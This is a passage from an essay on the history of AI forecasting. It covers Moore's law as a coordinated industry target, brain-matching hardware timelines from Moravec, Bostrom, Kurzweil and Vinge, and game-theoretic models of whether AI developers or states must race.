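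MacKenzie's main example is the supercomputer industry. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast machines would improve, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie that he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A microchip expert told the designer to expect chips about four times as fast, so he used several processors in parallel to get the remaining factor of 2.5. Designers also avoided aiming above the expected rate, since a more ambitious machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail. If many designers reason like this, progress will be steadier than the underlying science alone would make it.

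Chip makers especially need a shared target. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that making a chip takes many steps, and changing one requires changing others. Different firms supply the tools and materials, and no firm can see everything its suppliers and competitors are doing. Moore's law gives them all a date to work towards. Mody thinks even chief executives are largely locked in because they believe everyone else is.

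Intel had good reason to encourage this belief, because it could keep to Moore's law only if other companies developed the necessary equipment in time. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Intel and Fairchild, Gordon Moore's previous company, describes how Moore and his colleagues promoted the law throughout the industry. They also set up national and later international roadmaps, in which experts listed what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve and by when. The international roadmap looked about fifteen years ahead. In a remark quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Moore said he came to accept the name "Moore's law" once it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

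Moore's law has also been easier to keep because people have revised it. Mollick (2006) traces several versions that replaced one another as the industry changed. Moore's original forecast concerned the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest to make, and he based it on a graph with five points. When he slowed the predicted rate in 1975, he relied partly on a new kind of memory chip that failed because background radiation disrupted it. He predicted the new rate correctly but not when it would begin. By the early 1980s, people were applying the law mainly to memory chips, which held more transistors than processors did.

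Belief alone cannot keep a trend going, and MacKenzie did not claim that it could. Many confident predictions about technology fail because the physics is too hard or the product is too expensive. The international roadmap was not essential to the trend. The industry stopped updating it around 2016, and by Kurzweil's figures computing per dollar kept growing, although a successor had replaced the roadmap.

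MacKenzie's most relevant case for AI is the development of more accurate nuclear missiles. Opponents feared that greater accuracy would make a first strike tempting, but they often did not resist it because they assumed that it was inevitable and that arms control could not prevent it. MacKenzie thought their failure to object helped make it possible.

### Ceruzzi's case for determinism

Paul Ceruzzi, a historian of computing, argued in 2005 that Moore's law might be a case of technological determinism. He restated the problem in the IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*. Historians of technology generally hold that politics and culture shape technical change, but chip density has grown at nearly the same rate since the 1960s, through upheavals in both. Ceruzzi admitted he was being provocative, but he found the curve "unnerving".

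Ceruzzi is right that the regularity needs an explanation. But the cultural changes he mentions, such as protest movements, are weak evidence for determinism, because they did little to reduce the demand for chips that helped sustain the curve. In the early 1960s the US government bought most integrated circuits, for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft, and businesses later became the main customers.

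The historian Thomas Misa replied to Ceruzzi's article that technical change is "a contingent construction shaped by political forces". Misa (2019) later took a middle position, arguing that the roadmaps made Moore's law self-fulfilling by getting firms to cooperate and synchronise their research. This accounts for what both historians noticed. A single firm faces something very much like determinism, since it will lose business if it falls behind a schedule that everyone else keeps, but the industry as a whole has more freedom because the schedule consists of its members' plans.

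The writer Kevin Kelly leans further towards determinism. According to Mody, he thinks the materials themselves set the pace of Moore's law. On his website, The Technium, Kelly describes a curve that correctly predicted the first satellite and an early Moon landing, when even enthusiasts expected to wait until about 2000. He asks whether the curve was a self-fulfilling prophecy or a sign of something deeper in technology. Later events favour a more ordinary explanation, which is that progress depended on government spending. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent heavily to beat each other into space. After the Americans won the race to the Moon, Congress cut the budget, and nobody has landed there since 1972.

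### Yudkowsky's plan to support the industry

Yudkowsky, who wanted Moore's law to lead to superhuman AI, made one of the clearest statements that it needs help. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he began in 1999, sets out what "Singularitarians", his word for people who work to bring the Singularity about, should do. Section 1.6, "Protecting the IT industry", says they must make sure that Moore's law "keeps on trucking".

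Yudkowsky's reasoning was economic. Chip factories kept getting more expensive, so manufacturers needed ever larger sales to pay for them. But ordinary software no longer strained the latest computers, and people had begun to wonder whether they needed new ones. Supercomputers increasingly consisted of thousands of ordinary processors, so weak desktop sales would eventually make them more expensive. He wanted to encourage software that used huge amounts of computing power and was useful enough to justify it. He also hoped that AI tools for programmers would keep the software industry healthy.

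If a small group of enthusiasts could help keep the growth of computing going by strengthening demand, a government could presumably slow it by weakening demand. That fits badly with the idea that the growth is inevitable. However, an appendix to the same plan quotes "Clemmensen's Law", which holds that the existing system is enough to reach the Singularity and that no modest change will hasten or delay it much.

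One can partly reconcile the two passages. Yudkowsky called the plan a description of how to change the future, not a forecast, and did not want a special campaign to save the software industry. Encouraging people to buy something useful is also easier than stopping them. But that makes the trend hard to reverse, which is a weaker claim than that nobody can reverse it. Yudkowsky marked much of the plan as obsolete after founding the Singularity Institute in 2000.

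### AI spending in 2026

The demand Yudkowsky hoped for has arrived, mostly from AI companies and the firms that run data centres for them. In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects that year, about twice as much as in 2025. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion. Much of this money goes on data centres and their chips.

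Spending on this scale matters more than the falling price of computing. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, as Kurzweil estimates, a company with a constant budget can buy about 1.7 times as much computing each year. If it also doubles its budget, it can buy about 3.4 times as much. A chart of the computing that AI companies use therefore reflects both a long-running fall in prices and a recent decision to spend far more.

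Spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long. If Alphabet kept doubling its budget every year, within eight years it would be spending more than the US economy now produces. Even without government intervention, growth in AI computing will therefore slow unless prices start to fall much faster. It could slow much earlier if investors lose confidence that AI will earn back what it costs.

The supply of chips also depends on what a few companies expect. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. This concentration is one reason some proposals for restraint rely on controlling chips. In January 2026 TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, up roughly a third from about $41 billion in 2025, while Alphabet was doubling its budget. A new chip factory takes years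 to build and is very expensive to leave idle, so TSMC's managers have to guess how long the boom will last. If they guess low, AI companies will get fewer chips a few years later, however much those companies are then willing to pay.

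## Singularity dates read off the curve, and the urgency they created

Chip makers extend the curve of computing power a few years ahead to decide when to build a factory, but in the 1990s several writers extended it by decades to work out when a machine would match the human brain. Most of their dates fell between 2005 and 2045, close enough that anyone who believed the predictions had to ask what they could finish before then.

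### The calculation

A forecaster needs three numbers: how much computing a brain does, how much a computer does today, and how long computing takes to double. The computer then catches up in

year = start + D × log₂(computing needed ÷ computing available)

where D is the doubling time in years. The logarithm gives the number of doublings that would close the gap.

The best-known inputs come from Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine article of December 1999. Moravec began with the retina because scientists understood its circuits well and he had long experience of programming robots to do similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer must carry out about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) to match it. The brain weighs about 75,000 times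 as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so Moravec multiplied by that ratio and rounded the result up to 100 million MIPS. The best desktop computers of the time ran at 1,000 MIPS.

The gap was therefore a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 doublings, which would take about 25 years to close at 18 months per doubling and 33 years at two years per doubling. Moravec compared the brain with a typical PC, which made the gap a millionfold, and expected it to close in 30 or 40 years. The table applies the formula to both gaps, counting from 2000, and recalculates the PC gap for cases where his figure for the brain is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

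| Gap between computer and brain | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (desktop, if the brain needs 100 times less) | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
| 100,000 (desktop, Moravec's estimate) | 2017 | 2025 | 2033 |
| 1 million (typical PC, Moravec's estimate) | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 10 million (desktop, if the brain needs 100 times more) | 2023 | 2035 | 2047 |

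A hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power is only 6.6 doublings, so it moves the date by 10 years at the 18-month rate and 13 at the two-year rate. This makes the method attractive, since a forecaster can be badly wrong about neuroscience and still miss by only a decade or so. A mistake about the doubling time can do more damage because it multiplies the whole gap. Moravec's article says that computing per dollar doubled every year in the 1990s, a pace that would close a millionfold gap in 20 years, and a draft of the article, *Robots Among Us*, does say "twenty or thirty". The slower rates proved more accurate. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, an updated version from 2008, put a few of the best desktops at 50,000 MIPS, so they had doubled in speed about every 18 months since 1999. Apple's laptops had taken about two years to double.

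### Money and software

The formula gives a date for hardware at a chosen price, and the date depends heavily on that price. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled how his own dates had moved. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could match the brain in about ten years by wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he saw that nobody would pay for it. He then hoped for a weapons-laboratory budget, with which matching the brain would have taken about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he had stopped expecting even an AI supercomputer and asked when a $10,000 machine would be powerful enough, which gave 2020 or 2030. His last estimate was that a $1,000 personal computer would be powerful enough by about 2030.

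Over the same period, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold. But he also lowered the amount he assumed people would spend on a machine from a few billion dollars to $1,000, which raised the computing power needed per dollar by a further factor of more than a million. The date therefore moved mainly because of the spending assumption.

Moravec (1998) reports in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding per project fell roughly as fast as computers became cheaper, so a laboratory that had used one of the largest machines in the world around 1960 was using ordinary workstations by the late 1980s. Moravec offered this as a reason for optimism, since AI had hardly had a chance to benefit from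 better hardware. It also shows that funders can hold AI research back for thirty years while computing power keeps rising.

The curve also leaves out software. Moravec expected software to follow the hardware because robots had so far performed about as well as animals with similar computing power. On that basis he predicted a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He also predicted that perhaps by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with "lizardlike" minds of 5,000 MIPS, that could do almost any simple chore. The best desktops already had ten times that computing power by 2008. Robots that vacuumed floors were on sale by then, but none that could also dust the shelves and take out the rubbish.

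### Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil

Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 on the same hardware trend but didn't use a formula. He named specific years, which made his prediction testable, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising machine intelligence within thirty years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom laid out his arithmetic more openly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). His lower estimate of the brain's computing power was Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second. For his upper estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one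 between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such a machine.

Bostrom doubted that Moore's law could predict much beyond fifteen years. For the software, he thought neuroscientists might learn enough about the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years, but he called this "a wild guess". His conclusion depends as much on that guess as on his fairly careful date for the hardware.

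In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2023. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives the two dates he is best known for. He expects AI to match people at every task by 2029. By 2045 he expects people to have merged with their machines and become, in effect, a billion times more intelligent, which is what he means by the Singularity. Kurzweil claimed in 2010 that 86 per cent of his predictions had been accurate, though some independent estimates are much lower.

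The later date depends on the curve continuing for years after machines match people. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil around 2004 why progress would stay on the old line instead of shooting far above it if AIs that think thousands of times faster than people took over chip research. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AIs is what will keep the trend on track. Yudkowsky thought this treated the graph as the cause of progress, when human thinking had produced the graph.

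The similarity of these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasts all extend the same hardware trend. Bostrom even takes his lower estimate of the brain's computing power from Moravec's calculation based on the retina. All the forecasts could be wrong if AI depends mainly on something other than computing power.

### Yudkowsky's deadline

Yudkowsky wanted a superhuman AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. His plan says the target is "not the most likely date", though people sometimes quote these years as a failed prediction. The target was a deadline for getting AI working before nanotechnology, which in the sense made popular by the engineer Eric Drexler means machines that build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky believed nanotechnology would soon lead to a war that might kill everyone, and that only a superhuman intelligence could reliably prevent such a war.

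Yudkowsky worked out the deadline by a method he called "Current Rate No Singularity". For each technology, he asked when it would arrive if progress continued at its present pace, nobody made a special effort, and none of the other technologies on his list came first. His best guesses were 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. He based the nanotechnology date on Drexler's estimate of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995. He turned this estimate into a range, with a 95 per cent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020 and even odds by 2012, then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after news of breakthroughs and large investments.

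He used the gaps between the dates to judge how much work each route would need. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but he thought it was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, so a determined effort might close the gap. Uploading was thirty years behind and harder to accelerate, so he considered it practically hopeless.

The urgency came from comparing the expected date of AI with the expected date of a nanotechnology disaster. If nanotechnology was likely to destroy the world in 2010, every year that AI came sooner than 2020 improved the odds of survival. Without that threat, an AI due in 2020 would not have been a reason to hurry, and might well have been a reason to spend the twenty years preparing. The plan therefore depended on nanotechnology being both close and nearly always fatal, and neither claim came from the computing curve.

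### What a near date ruled out

Some people on the mailing lists preferred uploading because the first superhuman mind would then have started out as a person. In August 1999 a participant posting as den Otter argued that this was safer than trusting an AI, and that nothing would be lost by trying it. "Nothing but time", Yudkowsky answered in *Re: IA vs. AI* (1999), adding, "We don't *have* time." He was then using 2015 as the date for nanotechnology, and already thought his chances of developing AI before it arrived were falling into the 30–40 per cent range.

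Den Otter pointed out that if nanotechnology arrived in 2015, it would make uploading much easier, so uploading could hardly take until 2040. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, agreed that the 2040 date left nanotechnology out, and gave new estimates that started from its invention. Uploading would follow four years later, but military weapons would take only three months. His conclusion stayed the same, but it now depended on a war within those four years.

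Yudkowsky could not find a source for the 2040 date he had used to reject uploading as an approach. He had attributed it to an article by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, but den Otter checked and found that the article did not give that date. It concerned mapping the brain's structure, which Merkle thought possible with the technology of the next 10 to 20 years. Yudkowsky conceded the point and said he remembered the estimate from somewhere. He may still have been right that uploading would take longer than AI.

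The short deadline also lowered the standard for a successful AI. Yudkowsky wrote in the August post that he could not tell whether superhuman minds would be kind to people, and that one might as well flip a coin. Even on days when he put the chance of kindness at 10 per cent, he thought that chance was humanity's best hope of survival. He took a similar view in his plan, writing, "I don't think we can afford to be picky". Someone who expected fifty quiet years would have seen those odds as a strong reason to wait. Yudkowsky later disowned his writings from 2001 and earlier.

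Politics was also too slow. One of the plan's rules is "Don't meddle", by which Yudkowsky meant that Singularitarians should not get sidetracked into social or political problems. The rule is easy to understand given a ten-year deadline. Ireland first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. A similar effort begun in 2000 would have produced a treaty text only as Yudkowsky's deadline arrived, leaving no time to set up inspections.

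With the date so near, he at first thought a private team would probably be too slow. He wanted thousands of outside programmers and a whole AI industry to share the work and move as fast as the people who had built the Web. After founding the Singularity Institute, he replaced this plan with a private research team, mainly because he had come to think that a self-improving AI might need fewer resources. A deadline is a reason to choose whatever approach looks fastest, and his opinion of which was fastest changed within a year.

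Yudkowsky's *The next 100 months* (1999) is a timeline of how he hoped events would go, in which nobody outside the institute gets to decide anything. The institute announces that it is testing an AI in a jargon-filled press release that avoids the word "Singularity". On 8 January 2008 the program starts running on computers around the world that donate their spare capacity to charity once a month. It begins to redesign itself at nine in the morning, and the Singularity has happened everywhere, with "No time to panic", by two in the afternoon.

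People who expected the Singularity to be distant could reach the opposite conclusion. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to Kurzweil, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that people knew too little about such a remote event to say much of use, and that they would do better to work on other problems. Aaronson and Yudkowsky disagreed about more than the date, but the date alone could explain much of the difference in what they did.

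### When 2005 and 2010 passed

Supercomputer speeds continued to grow on schedule. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that the fastest machine had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, above Moravec's figure for the brain, and that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he added that he had only been setting out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought the probability of it arriving by then was below 50 per cent. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept the same range of dates for the Singularity. He thought hardware was still improving at the pace Moravec had projected, and called the Singularity the most likely outcome for the near future, barring a catastrophe.

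Yudkowsky's deadline passed with neither the AI nor the nanotechnology. That deadline was a target rather than a forecast, but his 1999 forecast of a nanotechnology war before 2015 and a self-improving AI in 2020 also failed on both counts. The plan did allow for slower progress and said only that nobody could count on having until 2020. Preparing for the early case was reasonable if hurrying added little risk. If hurrying meant accepting a coin flip on whether the AI would be kind, it added a great deal of risk, and there turned out to be more time.

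Around 2000 the Institute had worried that advanced AI would arrive too late, but by 2010 its supporters were arguing for caution. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, one of its advisers, had written about his own project and received many hostile comments from people who shared the Institute's outlook. He replied that October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), which disputed the idea that anyone who built an advanced AI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race.

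Yudkowsky also turned against reading dates off a curve. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argues that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. They cannot infer how much computing an AI needs from the brain's computing power, because an AI may use computing quite differently. He compares that inference to predicting human-level AI as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because the brain runs on 20 watts.

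The argument about the missing terms is sound, but the dialogue is unfair to Moravec. Its imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010, when a very expensive supercomputer would have enough power. The real Moravec says his 1980s calculation was for a $10,000 computer and gave 2020 or 2030. The comparison with watts also goes too far, because extra computing has let researchers run larger programs and more experiments, which extra electricity alone would not have done.

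Later forecasters kept the method but gave wider ranges of dates. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance of "transformative" AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. A forecast like this can inform a budget, but it does not give a single year to treat as a deadline.

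### The forecasts of late 2026

Some of the people who run AI research now give dates too. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported, in *"It's Soon"*, that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a less demanding standard, "Minimal AGI", which is roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks expected of an ordinary person. Legg puts the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). That figure is provisional, but he is confident that the chance is above half.

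Vinge's window stays open until the end of 2030, and both men's dates fall inside it. A human-level machine would fall short of the superhuman one Vinge had in mind, though he thought the superhuman one would follow shortly after. The people who extrapolated from the curve have already done better than the veteran AI researchers who, as Moravec recalled in 1998, scoffed at a few decades and suggested a few centuries.

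If superhuman AI arrives by 2030, Vinge will have predicted it correctly 37 years ahead. That would not show he was right to think nobody could prevent it, because predicting what will happen includes predicting what people will choose. Bostrom made this point about hardware in 1998, when he wrote that studies of what is physically possible reveal at best "what will happen given that people want it to happen".

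Two forecasters can give the same probability of human-level AI by a certain date while disagreeing about whether government limits would change it. Suppose one thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that governments will strictly limit AI development. She puts the probability of human-level AI by that date at 68 per cent without strict limits and 10 per cent with them, so her overall figure is 0.95 × 68 + 0.05 × 10, or about 65 per cent. A colleague who considers such limits useless puts it at 65 per cent either way. If governments do nothing and the AI arrives on time, both forecasters will look equally accurate, and nobody will have learned which of them was right about the limits.

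## The claim that if one party stops, another will build it

Vinge thought government limits would make no difference because of competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a ban would only give that advantage to somebody else. In the second part of his 1993 essay, which also circulates as *Technological singularity*, he concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

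Vinge still thought people could influence how the Singularity began. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where it may be hard to know which small push is the right one.

Vinge's claim about frightened governments is hard to accept as it stands. If every government feared the machine, the "someone else" would have to be a private group that no government could control, or a government that feared its rivals even more than the machine. Either could exist, but Vinge gave no reason to think that one must. His claim that *every* advance brings an advantage is more convincing. A better translation program is profitable and harmless, so nobody has much reason to forbid it, and a long series of such advances could lead to a dangerous machine without an obvious place to stop.

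Like the competitive pressure Dafoe describes, Vinge's argument holds only if a capable rival will not stop too and the prize for being first is large. Stopping is pointless only if the party that stops also loses more by stopping than it gains from the delay. That gain depends heavily on how far behind the rival is. A leader who stops may delay the machine by three years if the nearest rival is three years behind, but stopping alone achieves almost nothing if the rival is three weeks behind.

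### A game with two players

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6 units of whatever they value. If either races, a disaster occurs with probability d and leaves both with nothing. Without a disaster, a lone racer gets 10 and the other developer gets 2, and if both race, each gets 6 on average. The expected payoffs are therefore 10(1 − d) for a lone racer, 2(1 − d) for the developer who held back, and 6(1 − d) each if both race.

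| Probability of disaster | Both hold back | Lone racer | The one who held back | Both race | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 9 | 1.8 | 5.4 | No level is enough |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 17% |

When the probability of disaster is 0.1, each party does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 9 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 5.4 instead of 1.8 if the rival races. So both race and get 5.4, although each would have gotten 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge's argument holds in this case.

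At 0.6, holding back is now the best reply to a rival who holds back, because it gets a developer 6 and racing gets only 4. Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, because it gets 2.4 and holding back gets 0.8. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this kind of situation a trust dilemma and argues that a race between states to build superhuman AI would be one.

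The game changes from one kind to the other where 10(1 − d) = 6, which is at d = 0.4. Above that point, the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

p > 2(1 − d) / 3d

At d = 0.6 the threshold is 44 per cent. Two developers who agree about the danger will both hold back if each thinks the other is more than 44 per cent likely to hold back, and will both race if each thinks the chance is lower. The technology and the prize are the same in both cases. Someone who saw only the race might conclude that nobody could have prevented it, even though a change in expectations would have been enough.

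The payoffs are made up, and the switching point depends on them. If a lone racer could win 20 instead of 10, the probability of disaster would have to reach 0.7 before restraint could hold. If a disaster counted as −30 instead of zero, 0.1 would be enough. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher does a similar calculation, with zero as the value of nobody building the machine. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the probability of disaster passes 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

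The people deciding whether to build superhuman AI may not think extinction is at least nine times as bad as victory is good. One commenter pointed out that for a particular leader, superhuman AI might be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. A leader who thinks this way could rationally accept a risk that most people would find appalling.

### How a race erodes safety

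*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

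Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level s and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the extra risk costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

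s = µ / en

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Neither team wants a disaster, and either would gladly see both be more careful, but neither can do better by being more careful alone.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The figures in the table come from their formulas with µ = 1, so the largest possible difference in capability counts as much as the largest possible difference in safety.

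| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If all teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and in these examples, so does having more teams. Less obviously, the risk also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting corners on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to do the same to stay ahead. Teams without this information don't have these reasons to cut corners.

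There are exceptions. When enmity is low, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself, as the rows for 0.5 show. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. At µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two.

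Armstrong and colleagues assumed a race when they built this model, so it cannot show that a race is unavoidable, though people sometimes cite it as proof. In the model, some team always builds the AI, even if all of them choose complete safety, and no team can decide not to build. Armstrong and colleagues found that competition can make a technology more dangerous than any of the competitors would like. That is a reason to reduce the number of teams or the hostility between them, and they recommend merging teams and building trust. It also counts against joining a race as another team, unless the newcomer differs from the others in a way the model leaves out.

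### Conditions for cooperation

Companies in many industries would profit from getting to market sooner, but most do not abandon safety to do it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why drug companies, for example, do not keep cutting safety to beat each other to market. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it.

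All three were then at OpenAI, and they applied this to AI companies. By "cooperating" they meant keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing on research. They used the same comparison of expected payoffs that gives the confidence levels in the two-player game, and from it they drew five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- *High trust*: each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
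- *Shared upside*: mutual cooperation is worth a lot.
- *Low exposure*: a company that cooperates alone does not lose much.
- *Low advantage*: a company that exploits the others' cooperation does not gain much.
- *Shared downside*: everyone does badly if nobody cooperates.

Governments and companies can change most of these. In the two-player game with a 0.1 probability of disaster, a player who races alone gets 3 more than if both held back. A fine or legal liability that reduced the lone racer's payoff by more than 3 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even though the AI would be no more dangerous.

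Somebody has to impose such penalties. Askell and colleagues compare two industry self-regulation schemes. The American nuclear industry's scheme, which sends inspectors to power stations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, perhaps because it is backed by a government regulator that can punish offenders. The world's governments have no such authority above them, so the comparison with drug companies is much less useful when the rivals are states.

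Askell and colleagues also question whether being first is as valuable as people think. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business researchers have found that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. AI could be different if progress came in a sudden leap. A company might then be years ahead before customers or courts could react, and it would have little reason to worry about how others would treat it later.

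Repeated dealings normally make cooperation easier, because each side can reward good behaviour and punish bad. Trust and distrust also tend to reinforce themselves. Askell and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that companies care only about profit, but they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. The claim that "someone else will" can be self-fulfilling too, because an executive who says it in public gives rivals a reason to expect that their own restraint would not be matched.

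### Models from 2025 and 2026

Abraham, Kavner and Moon work at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to succeed gets A, the second gets B, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of coming first falls from one half to x. Accelerating against a slower rival is therefore worth

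(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, both can safely develop at the normal pace as long as each expects the other to. The formula is a useful corrective to talk about the size of the prize because it shows the importance of how much accelerating improves a country's chance of getting it. Suppose that coming first is worth 8 more than coming second. Accelerating is then worth 2 if it raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent, but only 0.4 if it raises it to 55 per cent.

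Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until one succeeds. If success is probably many rounds away, the threat of a permanent race can keep both countries at the normal pace even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both are better off at that pace in the meantime than they would be racing. If success could come in the very next round, the threat has almost no deterrent effect. Believing that superhuman AI is close therefore makes agreements harder to keep, even if the belief is false. Another RAND study, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds existential risks that accumulate over time and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

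*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines a race in which one country is ahead of the other. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper assumes that a country that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader would win an even contest 88 per cent of the time. By the paper's formulas, the leader should hold back whatever its rival does once a disaster is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, while the laggard should keep racing until a disaster is about 3.6 times as bad.

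Between those two values, the other country will race, and the leader still does better by pausing. This contradicts the usual inference from "they won't stop" to "so we mustn't". But the result holds only because a country that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model can still win. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning only from 88 to about 62 per cent, and even when both countries pause, one of them eventually gets superintelligence. So the model compares careful development with hasty development, and we can learn little from it about a ban.

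*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. While the more advanced company's AI is ahead of the safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The companies care only about profits, so any concern for the public would make restraint easier than the model implies.

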